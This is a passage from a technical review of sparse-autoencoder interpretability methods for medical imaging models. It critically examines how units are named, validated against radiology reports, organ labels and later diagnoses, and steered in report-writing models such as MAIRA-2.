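Explained variance measures how much better the SAE reconstructs the embeddings than a guess that always returns the average embedding x̄:

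1 − Σ‖x − x′‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the SAE in the worked example processed one scan of each concept alone and one of an effusion with a pacemaker, its explained variance would be 0.93, even though both units would have half the correct value for the last scan.

High explained variance doesn't show that the units are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues still measured explained variance between 0.59 and 0.92 for their control, the encoder with random weights. Classifying anatomy from the control's codes gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the trained model's original embeddings. The DINOv3 SAEs reconstructed embeddings less accurately than the BiomedParse SAEs, but their units scored higher for monosemanticity.

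The number of units, or dictionary size, can also be misleading because some units may be dead, meaning they never activate. About 30 percent of the units in the MedCLIP SAE are dead. A dead unit rarely recovers by itself, because small changes to its weights don't affect the loss while the ReLU keeps it at zero.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a large component common to all the embeddings can cause dead units, which never activate. A unit whose weights point away from that component receives a strongly negative input for every image. The paper's formulas imply that, in the limit where the common component dominates, half the units in a ReLU SAE would be dead. In a TopK SAE with 8,192 units and k = 64, 99.2 percent would be dead, because the same 64 units would be selected for every image. MedCLIP's embeddings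 may have a large common component, but Renzulli and colleagues subtracted the average embedding before training, so something else, perhaps the L1 penalty, probably caused most of their dead units.

To keep units from dying, Gao and colleagues started each unit's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder vector and added a loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed. Up to 90 percent of units died without such measures, compared with 7 percent in their largest SAE, which had 16 million units. Even with extra loss terms of this kind, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs still had many dead units in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data, when only about 15 units were active per input.

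Some of those units activated occasionally, so they were not strictly dead. The distinction matters for rare diseases because a researcher could easily mistake a working detector for a dead unit. A perfect detector for a finding present in one scan in 10,000 would stay inactive on a random sample of 2,800 scans about three times out of four.

### Three ways to name a unit

The simplest method gives each unit the label it correlates with most strongly. This takes little compute and needs no second model, but it can only use labels that someone has already assigned. With CheXpert's labels, a unit that responds to pacemakers would be labeled "support devices" at best. The method also labels every unit, even when its strongest correlation is tiny. On 2,800 X-rays, a unit unrelated to any of 14 independent labels would typically still have a correlation of about 0.04 with one of them.

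A second method is to ask a model or a person to describe the images that activate the unit. The description depends on the instructions. Renzulli and colleagues told MedGemma to be "as specific as possible" and to ignore any images that didn't fit. If a unit responded to both effusions and pacemakers, MedGemma could follow these instructions by describing only the effusions, which would hide that the unit was polysemantic.

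Wesp and colleagues tried to get broader descriptions by choosing the five least similar images from a unit's top 20. They gave these to MedGemma along with details such as the scan type, anatomy and patient demographics. A separate copy of MedGemma was then given the same images and had to pick the right description out of five. It picked correctly for 70 of BiomedParse's 100 most monosemantic units and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But the four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen units, so some could have been easy to reject, such as a description of a head MRI for images of the abdomen.

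Descriptions of units are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a language-model unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well, because the scoring method gave too little weight to cases that fit the explanation but didn't activate the unit. Similarly, in radiology, "pleural effusion" could fit every image that activates a unit for large left-sided effusions, even though other effusions don't activate it.

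Human reviewers can also disagree about what to call a unit. Metzger and colleagues imagine a unit that activates for "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage). One physician might name it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses.

The third method needs neither labels nor example images. Mahajan (2026), in *Discover-then-name*, describes how it works for CLIP. It compares the unit's decoder vector dⱼ with the text embedding T(t) of every term t in a vocabulary, and picks the closest:

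name of unit j = the term t with the highest cos(dⱼ, T(t))

The idea is that if only one unit is active, the reconstructed embedding should match a caption that mentions only that unit's concept.

Haque and colleagues used this method to name units in Merlin. They drew their vocabulary from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terminologies, and had ChatGPT add synonyms. Renzulli and colleagues avoided the method because they considered a robust medical vocabulary too difficult to build.

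The rule always returns a name, since some term must be the closest. Haque and colleagues set no minimum similarity, so a unit that represents nothing recognizable still gets a medical term. Even a random direction in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the nearest of 1,024 random terms. A reader can't tell from the name alone whether the match was better than that.

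Several units can also get the same name. Haque and colleagues made the number of units equal to the number of terms so that each unit would match exactly one concept, but this doesn't prevent duplicates. If each of 1,024 units were assigned one of 1,024 terms at random, only about 650 terms would be used. Mahajan shows two CLIP units that were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two terms to the vocabulary gave the units separate names.

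When "bridge" was missing from the vocabulary, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each type. A gap in a medical vocabulary could cause a more serious error. If the vocabulary contained disease names but no device names, a pacemaker unit might be named "heart failure", which would make a shortcut look like a legitimate medical reason.

### The modality gap

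CLIP-style models usually place images and text in different regions of the embedding space, although comparing decoder vectors with text embeddings assumes that they share one. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe image and text embeddings as lying in separate cones, a separation called the modality gap. Two unrelated images can have more similar embeddings than an image and its own caption. Contrastive training permits this because it only requires the right caption to be closer to the image than the wrong ones are.

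If the gap were just a constant offset, it could lower the similarity between a decoder vector and every term without changing which term ranked first. It would still be hard to set a minimum similarity, because even correct matches might have low values. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average text embedding from each term embedding, would remove such an offset.

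Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the gap between image and text embeddings is more than an offset. Many SAE units for general-purpose models activate only for images or only for text. Some of the image-only units represent information that captions lack, such as how an image was cropped. In radiology, scanner noise might produce such a unit, and the nearest-term rule would assign it a medical term even though none would be right. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that any mismatch between Merlin's images and text affects the names they give to units.

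A possible remedy is to train one SAE on both images and captions, with a small reward for activating the same units for an image and its caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts. When the concepts had the same directions in images and text, the reward raised the score for how well the units matched the known concepts from 0.29 to 0.52. It had no effect when the directions differed, which suggests that it doesn't create false links between images and text. Radiology has the necessary pairs of scans and reports, but these experiments used only general-purpose models.

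### Starting from a list of words

The naming problem disappears if every direction in the dictionary is the embedding of a known word. This is the approach of SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, introduced for ordinary photographs. They collected 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions and embedded them with CLIP's text encoder. For each image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimize

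‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ

where the columns of C are the embeddings of the words and no weight may be negative. To reduce the modality gap, the method first subtracts the average embedding from images and words separately. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) identifies the fixed dictionary as the main difference from *Discover-then-name*, which learns its directions first and attaches words to them later.

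SpLiCE also has no encoder to train, because it solves this problem separately for each image. This helps when concepts occur together. If SpLiCE used the three directions from the worked example, with λ = 0.1, it would give the effusion with a pacemaker the code (0.8, 0.8, 0), compared with (0.5, 0.5, 0) from the SAE. An effusion alone would get a weight of 0.9. The search avoids the interference, but the L1 penalty still shrinks the weights.

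Bhalla and colleagues typically described an image with 5 to 20 words. In one test on face photographs, they removed the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear". Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Their method also exposed a bias in a public image collection, where "swimwear" was among the most common concepts for pictures of women but not of men.

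The reconstructed embeddings worked well for many classification tasks, but they were often no closer to the originals than reconstructions from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to "non-semantic" information that words are not meant to capture. A less favorable explanation is that the list lacked the right words. The researchers found that many bird species and dog breeds in ImageNet could not be described in one or two words, and adding their names improved accuracy considerably. A list taken from internet captions would suit radiology even less, since a finding may need a phrase such as "loculated right pleural effusion".

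The method assumes that concepts add up in the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues devised the pasted-image test of this assumption, which Renzulli and colleagues later applied to MedCLIP. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings averaged about 0.76 for CLIP and 0.97 for MedCLIP. MedCLIP's figure may be higher because chest X-rays resemble one another.

Later work has used SpLiCE and tried to improve on it. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) compared it with a statistical method for finding concepts. That method's reconstructions became more accurate as the number of concepts grew. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) used SpLiCE to compare the word weights of prompts before and after training tuned them as lists of numbers. It did not test whether changing those weights altered the model's predictions.

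The modality gap makes exact reconstruction from words the wrong goal, in the view of Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. Their method, GRACE, instead tries to preserve the similarities between images, so that two images with similar embeddings also have similar reconstructions. It is trained on many images rather than solving each one separately. They compared it with SpLiCE and with EXPLAIN-R, which uses a separate captioning model to find concepts. On ImageNet, the results were:

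| Embedding used | Accuracy (percent) | CLIP's predictions preserved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| GRACE | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The comparison gives GRACE some advantage over SpLiCE, because GRACE was trained on ImageNet with words from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE used its general list. Even so, GRACE's reconstructions changed about 40 percent of CLIP's predictions. For those images, the words that explain the reconstructed embedding may not explain CLIP's original prediction. Peirone and colleagues tested only ordinary images and videos, so it is unclear how many of a radiology model's predictions would change.

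A fixed list is convenient when an auditor knows which concepts to check. It is less useful for finding an unexpected shortcut, such as the extra brightness in the X-ray experiments. If no term on the list describes brightness, SpLiCE can only assign it to other words or leave it in the reconstruction error. An SAE could learn a separate unit for brightness, but someone would still have to recognize what the images that activate it have in common.

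## Do the extracted units match clinical concepts?

A naming method assigns a name to every unit, even one that represents nothing recognizable, so researchers must check separately whether the names are right. They have compared units with radiology reports, organ labels and later diagnoses, and have generated reports from the units' names and scored those reports. Clinicians have judged very little of this work directly.

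### Checking names against radiology reports

Haque and colleagues named each of Merlin's units after the medical term closest to its decoder vector. They tested the names on two collections of abdominal CTs, MerlinPlus (25,494 scans) and AbdomenAtlas 3.0 (9,262 scans from 17 public datasets), with a separate SAE for each. For every scan, they gave MedGemma the radiology report and the names of the 25 most active units. MedGemma classified each name as aligned with the report, unaligned or uncertain. The aligned score is the share of names classified as aligned.

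The median aligned score was about 0.30 to 0.35 on MerlinPlus, so a typical scan's report supported roughly eight of the 25 names. On AbdomenAtlas, the median was below 0.1, and MedGemma classified more than 80 percent of the names as unaligned. Adding the next ten most active units lowered the score moderately on MerlinPlus, which suggests that reports support the names of highly active units more often than those of less active ones.

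Reports omit some findings, which lowers the score. Suppose 15 of the 25 names are right for a scan, but the radiologist mentioned only eight of those findings. The report gives no evidence for the other seven, so MedGemma may classify them as unaligned. The score is then 0.32, although 60 percent of the names are right. Haque and colleagues define "unaligned" as a contradiction between the name and the report, but acknowledge that it also covers findings the report doesn't mention.

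Haque and colleagues think that shorter or differently written reports also explain much of the gap between the two collections. This is plausible, but Merlin may also work less well on scans from so many sources, or the smaller collection may have produced a worse SAE. They could distinguish between these explanations by applying the MerlinPlus SAE to AbdomenAtlas, or by asking radiologists to look for the unsupported findings in a sample of the scans.

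The score can also be too high. Reports on abdominal CTs usually describe the organs one by one, so almost any report would support a name such as "liver". The vocabulary also contains synonyms, so a single finding in the report could support several names. A simple control would be to give each scan the names from another patient's scan. If the score stayed near 0.3, the names would carry little information about the individual patient. Haque and colleagues don't report this control or apply the same test to Merlin's original dimensions. The scores barely changed when they made MedGemma's answers more random, but this shows only that MedGemma was consistent.

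Their examples suggest that some names are too vague to check. In the lowest-scoring scans, many active units had names such as "patchy", "necrotic" and "hyperdense", which describe how a tissue looks without identifying the tissue. MedGemma mostly classified these names as uncertain. In typical scans, the unsupported names were often details of procedures or rare findings.

The size of the SAE is also unclear. Haque and colleagues say that it has one unit for each vocabulary term, but also that it has twice as many units as the embedding has dimensions. Assuming the embedding has 512 dimensions, both can be true only if the vocabulary contains exactly 1,024 terms, and they don't give the vocabulary's size.

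### Comparing patients with and without an active unit

A stricter test is whether a unit's name can distinguish patients who activate the unit from patients who don't. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied this test to three kinds of data from 14,652 patients at Stanford. They trained one SAE on Merlin's embeddings of abdominal CTs (the 2,048-number version, not the 512-number one), one on a text model's embeddings of the radiologists' written findings, and one on embeddings of laboratory results. The SAEs produced 343 image units, 3,315 report units and 627 laboratory units.

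To name a unit, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, data from 20 patients with high unit activity and 20 with little or none. They asked it to describe in one sentence what set the high-activity patients apart. For image units, the data were the patients' radiology reports, not their scans. To test the name, the researchers had Gemini sort shuffled data from 40 other patients into the two groups, after telling it that half belonged to each. They called a unit interpretable if Gemini sorted at least 30 of the 40 patients (75 percent) correctly.

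By this standard, 88.6 percent of the report units and 52.5 percent of the image units were interpretable. A judge that guessed would reach 30 out of 40 less than once in 500 attempts, so chance can't explain these results. The high figure for report units is unsurprising because their embeddings came from the same kind of text that Gemini read. Most of the report units' names also passed elsewhere, 76.6 percent at a community hospital and 86.7 percent at the Mayo Clinic.

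A name that passes this test may still be a poor guide to when the unit is active, because half of the patients in the test have high activity and the other half have almost none. Suppose a unit is highly active in only 2 percent of patients, and its name correctly classifies 75 percent of both groups. Among 1,000 patients, the name would fit 15 of the 20 with high activity and 245 of the 980 others, so only about 6 percent of the patients who fit the name would have high activity.

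Holland and colleagues conclude that radiologists do not consistently document nearly half of the tested image concepts. Another possible explanation is that some of those units have no single meaning. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gemini fails in both cases.

Radiologists can sometimes identify the meaning of a unit that failed the test by looking at the scans that activate it. Image unit I76 failed, but radiologists found severely distended bowel loops filled with fluid in scans that activated it. Holland and colleagues say that radiologists could also identify a meaning for many of the other unexplained units, but they don't say how many. The figure of 52.5 percent therefore probably underestimates the share of image units that have a recognizable meaning.

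To save computation, Holland and colleagues named only the 397 of 4,285 units that predicted at least one later disease. The other units may be harder or easier to name.

### Organ labels, in scans without disease

Organ labels avoid the problem of silent reports because software can mark every organ in an image. Wesp and colleagues used such labels to score each unit on the ten CT or MRI slices that activated it most strongly:

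score = coherence × specificity

Coherence is the average overlap between the organs in two of the slices, computed as the number of organs in both divided by the number in either. Specificity is 1 − H / log 121, where H is the entropy of the organ counts and 121 is the number of labels. It equals 1 if only one organ ever appears and falls as the counts spread over more organs. Four hypothetical units show how the score behaves:

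| Organs in the ten strongest slices | Coherence | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain in all ten | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same 4 organs in all ten | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same 20 organs and bones in all ten | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| The brain in five, a thigh bone in the other five | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

The last unit is plainly polysemantic, yet it scores as well as a unit that responds consistently to one level of the upper abdomen, where a slice may contain 20 labeled structures. The score therefore favors parts of the body where a slice shows few organs. This matters when comparing models because Wesp and colleagues averaged only the ten best units in each SAE, and those units may respond to different parts of the body in different models.

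The best SAE scored 0.714 for DINOv3, 0.394 for BiomedParse and 0.202 for the control with random weights. Wesp and colleagues say the control falls well below both trained models, but its range of scores overlaps with BiomedParse's. The control has the same design as BiomedParse, so it shows how much BiomedParse gained from training. A fair control for DINOv3 would be an untrained DINOv3, since DINOv3 processes images differently from BiomedParse.

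DINOv3's advantage is still surprising, because it wasn't specially trained on medical images. Wesp and colleagues suggest that a rich representation matters more than specialized medical training. But they compared only two models, which also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't show why DINOv3 did better.

A few units carried much of the information about anatomy. The ten best units for BiomedParse reached 87.8 percent of the full embedding's AUROC, and the ten best for DINOv3 reached 82.4 percent. These percentages overstate the units' performance, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. BiomedParse's full embedding had an AUROC of 0.907, so its ten best units reached about 0.80, or 73 percent of the improvement over guessing. For DINOv3, the figure is 61 percent. By the published measure, even the random-weight control, at its best AUROC of 0.651, would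 reach 72 percent of BiomedParse's full performance.

Good performance with ten units doesn't show that an SAE is necessary. Ten of PILLAR-0's original dimensions detected a typical chest finding as well as all 1,152 did. Wesp and colleagues don't report how well the ten best original dimensions of BiomedParse or DINOv3 performed, so we don't know how much the SAE contributed.

MedGemma successfully matched descriptions to 83 of 100 units for DINOv3 and 70 of 100 for BiomedParse, but this is also limited evidence, because it judged each description by the same five images it had used to write it. A match shows that the description fits those images, but not that other images fitting the description would activate the unit. The 100 units were also the most promising of up to 8,192.

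A search can return the wrong body region when a model lacks a suitable unit. Wesp and colleagues searched for abdominal CT slices from an elderly patient, using a language model to choose units whose descriptions matched. DINOv3 had three units specific to abdominal CT, and the search returned abdominal slices. BiomedParse had only units that mixed CT with MRI, and the search returned chest slices. Neither search handled the patient's age reliably.

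The most serious limitation is that the dataset's 1,844 scans cover only normal anatomy. The results show that units can correspond to organs, scan types and imaging planes, but not whether they can correspond to tumors, effusions or fractures. Even if the dataset included disease, the organ labels could not be used to distinguish a disease unit from an organ unit. If one unit responded to every liver slice and another only to livers with a tumor, the strongest slices for both could contain the same organs and get the same score.

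### Writing reports from units

If the names of a scan's active units are accurate, it should be possible to write a radiology report from them. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) tried this with SAE-Rad, one of the earliest applications of SAEs to radiology. SAE-Rad expanded the 768 dimensions of Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder trained on images without reports, into 49,152 units. An average X-ray activated about 14 of them.

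For each unit, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the reports of the ten X-rays that most strongly activated the unit and described what they had in common. To report on a new X-ray, Claude combined the descriptions of the active units into a findings section. Neither step required training Claude.

The units covered much more than common diseases. The published examples include units for deep brain stimulators, orthopedic rods and screws, body piercings, bowel obstruction and X-rays with inverted colors. Some units combine several things, such as a catheter in the right jugular vein and wires from heart surgery, or a normal X-ray of a woman.

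Claude's instructions could hide polysemantic units. Claude had to find a single feature, joining several elements with "and" if necessary and avoiding "or", so it could not accurately describe a unit that responded to either a pacemaker or an effusion. Holland and colleagues allowed "or" in their descriptions.

Abdulaal and colleagues scored the generated reports on 3,403 test images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports. RadFact uses a language model to check whether each sentence in one report follows from the other. The CheXpert score measures whether the two reports agree on 14 common labels. Both run from 0 to 100 here:

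| Method | RadFact | CheXpert score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the report of the most similar training X-ray | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent, an earlier report-writing model | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

SAE-Rad did better than copying a similar patient's report, so the descriptions of active units contain useful information about the X-ray. MAIRA-2 did better still, but it had more training data, and its figures come from its developers' evaluation. RadFact also counts correct findings as errors when the original report omits them. In one case, SAE-Rad's report included a dialysis catheter visible in the image but missing from the radiologist's report.

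These scores don't show whether any particular unit has the right name. A correct sentence may draw on several units, and a wrong name may do little harm if other active units compensate. Names based on reports can also include information that no single image contains. One generated report describes the lungs as "stable compared to prior imaging", although the encoder receives only the current X-ray. The phrase may have come from the reports Claude read when it named the units, or from an earlier report on the same patient if Claude had access to one.

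Altering units provides more direct evidence about their meaning. Abdulaal and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a chest X-ray from a Rad-DINO embedding. Raising a unit named for pacemakers made a pacemaker appear in the generated X-ray, and lowering the unit removed it. A unit for an enlarged heart behaved similarly. This is good evidence that those two units match their names, but the researchers chose them by hand and did not measure how often the method worked for other units.

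They also asked a radiologist to correct the reports without knowing which method had produced them. The radiologist read ten X-rays, each with a report from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying method, making 30 reports and 165 sentences in total:

| Method | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Errors with a significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a similar report | 44 | 35 | 5 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 | 8 |
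| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 | 3 |

Abdulaal and colleagues emphasize that SAE-Rad needed fewer edits and that its edited sentences had serious errors about half as often. But three serious errors against eight could easily be chance, especially with only ten X-rays. The radiologist also changed or removed three-quarters of SAE-Rad's sentences, although most of those edits had no clinical importance. The paper calls the radiologist a specialist but gives the grade as ST3, which in Britain is the third year of specialty training. The radiologist judged sentences and never saw the units, so the study is evidence only about the quality of the reports.

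CEMRAG, a more recent system described in *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG* (Soda, Salmè and colleagues, 2026), avoids the naming problem by starting from a fixed list of medical terms taken from training reports. Like SpLiCE, it expresses each X-ray's embedding as a weighted sum of a few of these terms. The terms with the largest weights become keywords. A language model then writes a report from these keywords, the reports of similar X-rays and image tokens from the new X-ray. The keywords are meant to help the model decide which parts of the other patients' reports apply.

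Soda and colleagues tested CEMRAG on MIMIC-CXR and a second public collection, IU X-Ray. They report that it scored higher on automatic measures of language and clinical content than systems that used only similar reports or only keywords. This suggests the keywords carry useful information, but it doesn't show that each one is correct.

The keywords may also fail to explain the report. They come from a CLIP encoder, while the image tokens come from a separate medical encoder. If the keywords include "chest drain" and the report mentions a pneumothorax, the language model may have relied on the keyword, on a similar patient's report or on the image tokens. A reader can't tell which of these the model used just by seeing what it received.

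### Units that predict later disease

Researchers can also test a unit's name against patients' later diagnoses. A unit that represents disease of the aorta, for example, should predict heart attacks better than it predicts unrelated conditions. Holland and colleagues measured how strongly each of their 4,285 units predicted 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan. Of more than 600,000 unit-diagnosis pairs, 4,463 passed a strict threshold for statistical significance, and 74.3 percent of those replicated at the community hospital.

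Many of the results fit the units' names. A report unit named for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and enlarged veins predicted primary liver cancer, a known complication of cirrhosis, in all four patient groups, including the one in which the researchers first found the link. An image unit named for hardened arteries in the aorta predicted 21 cardiovascular diagnoses, and 11 of these links remained after the researchers adjusted for age, smoking, other units and several other factors. An image unit named for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) predicted 68 diagnoses, but 54 of these links disappeared after adjustment, which makes sense if ascites is mainly a sign of other serious illnesses.

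However, a unit that mixes related findings could make the same predictions. A unit that responded to both ascites and an enlarged spleen might also predict liver disease, since both are common in cirrhosis. Checking predictions is therefore a better way to catch a badly wrong name than to show that a unit has only one meaning.

Unit I87, the image unit that predicted the most diagnoses, has no clear name. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, spread over every group of diseases, and 52 of these links remained after adjustment. It correlated most strongly with previous gallbladder removal and less strongly with cirrhosis and liver transplants, but none of these fully explained its predictions. The researchers covered parts of 15 scans and found that the unit relied on the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins.

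Holland and colleagues suggest that I87 may represent a previously unrecognized sign of disease. It could also be a polysemantic unit that responds to several known signs of poor health, which would explain the long list of diagnoses and the number of organs involved. A radiologist could investigate this by comparing scans that activate I87 equally strongly but differ in their known findings.

Other units have names that combine distinct findings. One image unit stands for both hardened arteries and colon disease, and another for fluid in the abdomen, around the lungs and under the skin. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some units may not be monosemantic. They give three possible reasons: the original embedding may mix the findings, the SAE may have failed to separate them, or the findings may occur together so often that the data give little basis for separating them.

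### What counted as a match

The studies' success rates can't be compared directly because each measured something different:

| Study | What had to match | Result | What a clinician judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | A unit's name and the patient's report | Median of 30 to 35 percent of names on MerlinPlus, under 10 percent on AbdomenAtlas | Nothing |
| Wesp and colleagues | A unit's description and five of its images | 83 and 70 of 100 selected units | Nothing |
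| Abdulaal and colleagues | A generated sentence and the X-ray | 14 of 59 sentences left unchanged | Sentences about ten X-rays |
| Holland and colleagues | A unit's name and the reports of active and inactive patients | 52.5 percent of selected image units | Scans for some unexplained units |

The same unit could pass one test and fail another. Suppose a unit responds to distended bowel but is named "liver". Nearly every abdominal report mentions the liver, so Haque and colleagues' test would usually count the name as supported. The name would fail Holland and colleagues' test, because reports would mention the liver whether or not the unit was active. If the unit were correctly named "distended bowel", it could fail both tests whenever radiologists left that finding out of their reports.

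None of the four studies tested the encoder's original dimensions the same way as the units. They show that some units match clinical concepts, but not that units match them more often than dimensions do. The MedSAE study did make that comparison with its detection scores, on which the SAE had only a modest advantage.

Clinicians had a role in two of the four studies, but they didn't check a representative sample of the units' names in either. Haque and colleagues leave validation by clinicians to future work, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. Radiologists could estimate the share of correct names to within about 10 percentage points by examining only 100 randomly chosen units, looking at scans with high, moderate and no activity for each.

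## What happens when a report-writing model's units are read and altered?

A unit that responds only to chest drains can be mislabeled "pneumothorax" because the two often occur together. Altering the unit is a stricter test of what it stands for. If raising it makes the model mention a drain and changes nothing else in the report, the unit stands for drains. If a pneumothorax appears as well, either the unit carries both concepts or the model has inferred one from the other.

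Researchers call this steering. In the simplest version, they add a multiple of the unit's decoder vector dⱼ to a hidden state h:

h′ = h + αdⱼ

A positive α should introduce or strengthen the concept, and a negative one should weaken or remove it. In July 2025, Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft published a test of this on MAIRA-2. They trained an SAE on the output of layer 15. Each time the model generated a token, they added the chosen vector at that layer to every token of the prompt and report. After trying strengths from 1 to 100, they settled on 10 and −10. These are large changes, because the average hidden state at that layer had a length of about 22. A vector of length 1 multiplied by 10 would shift it by nearly half its length, assuming they added it at the model's own scale.

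### Few units had accurate descriptions

The SAE was a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 units. Bouzid and colleagues later realized that they had accidentally reversed the sizes of its nested groups, which they say made the units slightly less interpretable.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, described each unit after reading 50 text examples, half of which activated it strongly and half not at all. It then used the description to predict which of up to 200 other examples would activate the unit. The detection score here is F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted examples that really activate the unit) with recall R (the share of activating examples that GPT-4o finds):

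F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Only 288 units (1.8 percent) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46 percent) scored below 0.5, the score coin flips would give. The scores in between are weak evidence, because a judge that always answered "yes" would get 0.67 on a balanced set. One unit, active on 87 percent of the sampled tokens, had a description about detailed comparison with earlier images and scored exactly 0.67. Recall was generally higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too broad.

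The best descriptions were much more specific than CheXpert's 14 labels. They included the placement or removal of chest tubes, a winding or calcified aorta, and surgical clips. A unit for a raised half of the diaphragm scored 0.97 although it was active on only 159 of 500,000 tokens. Other units concerned wording, such as the use of "however" or "possible".

Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o a placeholder instead of each X-ray, because other researchers had questioned how well GPT-4 models read chest X-rays. If a unit responded to something visible in the image but not mentioned in the text, GPT-4o would therefore describe the unit vaguely or wrongly, which could explain some of the low scores. Giving GPT-4o the findings section of the report in place of the image didn't increase the number of interpretable units, but the examples often contained part of that section already, so it may have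 added little.

The SAE also learned mostly from text. The researchers kept only the last token of each image, to avoid interpreting half an image, and removed the fixed parts of the prompt. That left about 219 tokens per study, at most three of them from images. Text tokens can carry information about the image, since the language model uses the image while writing, but the SAE had little chance to learn how MAIRA-2 represents image tokens.

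### Steering 67 units

Bouzid and colleagues steered 67 units, which they picked as a best case. Most had descriptions that scored above 0.85, and the rest were frequently active units with fairly high scores. The researchers steered each unit on 7,906 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o then compared each steered report with the original and rated, from 0 to 1, how much the described concept had changed (on-target) and how much everything else had changed (off-target). Any rating above 0.1 counted as a change.

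The most successful unit changed its own concept and nothing else in 11.3 percent of reports. About 35 percent of reports didn't change at all, and off-target changes were usually more common than on-target ones.

One unit was described as detecting pleural effusions. In one example, the original report noted a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung, possibly an early infection, and no effusion. With the unit raised, the report described a small left effusion, and the opacity became faint streaks that might be atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), although infection was still possible. GPT-4o rated the on-target change 1.0 and the off-target change 0.2. The off-target change makes medical sense because an effusion can compress the lung beside it, but it also made infection sound less likely. Altering this unit changed both its own concept and something else in 27.4 percent of reports.

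Other side effects had no such explanation. Raising a unit described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" added a right-sided pneumothorax and a left-sided effusion to the report, but no mention of a telephone call. In one report, lowering a pacemaker unit removed the mention of calcium in the aorta but left the pacemaker.

A successful steering result can also be clinically wrong. The unit behind the 11.3 percent represented clear lungs. In one case, steering changed a report of a new opacity concerning for pneumonia into a report of clear lungs. GPT-4o gave this full marks, which is correct for a test of the unit's meaning, but a doctor reading the steered report might miss a pneumonia.

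### Why did so much else change?

Some of the poor results come from the way GPT-4o scored the reports. If a report already describes effusions on both sides, raising the effusion unit should change nothing, yet this counts as a failure. The same is true of lowering a unit when its concept is already absent. A terse original such as "No significant interval change" can become a full description, which counts as a large off-target change. Bouzid and colleagues point out all three problems, which do not explain an invented pneumothorax.

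The lack of images is a poor explanation for the steering results, because the researchers had selected units whose descriptions worked well. But a good detection score shows only which text activates a unit, so the telephone unit may activate on a sentence about a call in an earlier report without causing MAIRA-2 to write one. The researchers suggest searching directly for units that affect the output.

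The steering method probably caused part of the damage. The unit for a raised diaphragm is normally active on 0.03 percent of tokens, but steering applies the same push to every token. Most tokens come from images, which made up very little of the SAE's training data, and steering them may have produced patterns that never occur in normal use. Bouzid and colleagues also think steering would improve with better choices of which tokens to change and by how much.

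They suggest that the units may still mix concepts, or that MAIRA-2 may represent some concepts in a way that no single direction captures. Either problem would be harder to fix.

Units that were active more often tended to steer better (a rank correlation of 0.40 among 50 units), perhaps because MAIRA-2 had learned common concepts more thoroughly. Units that worked well when raised also worked well when lowered (a correlation of 0.90), which the researchers take as a sign that the effect stays roughly linear well below a unit's normal activity. More simply, both correlations may partly reflect how often radiologists mention a finding. They comment on effusions in most reports, if only to rule them out, so there is nearly always a sentence to change, but they seldom mention scoliosis.

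### Choosing units by their effect on errors

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, published in May 2026, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues chose units by how switching each one off affected clinical errors, and dropped the requirement that a unit have a name. They worked with RadVLM and two other models that write chest X-ray reports, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne.

The researchers counted errors with GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's. GREEN counts the matching findings (M) and the clinically significant errors (E), and scores the report as M / (M + E). The researchers focused on four types of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.

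At each of four layers, the researchers kept the roughly 500 units whose average activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then set each unit to zero while the model rewrote reports for 100 validation cases. If errors of some type became rarer, they put the unit on a list to suppress. If errors became more common, the unit had been reducing them, so they put it on a list to boost. The final system sets suppressed units to zero and doubles boosted ones.

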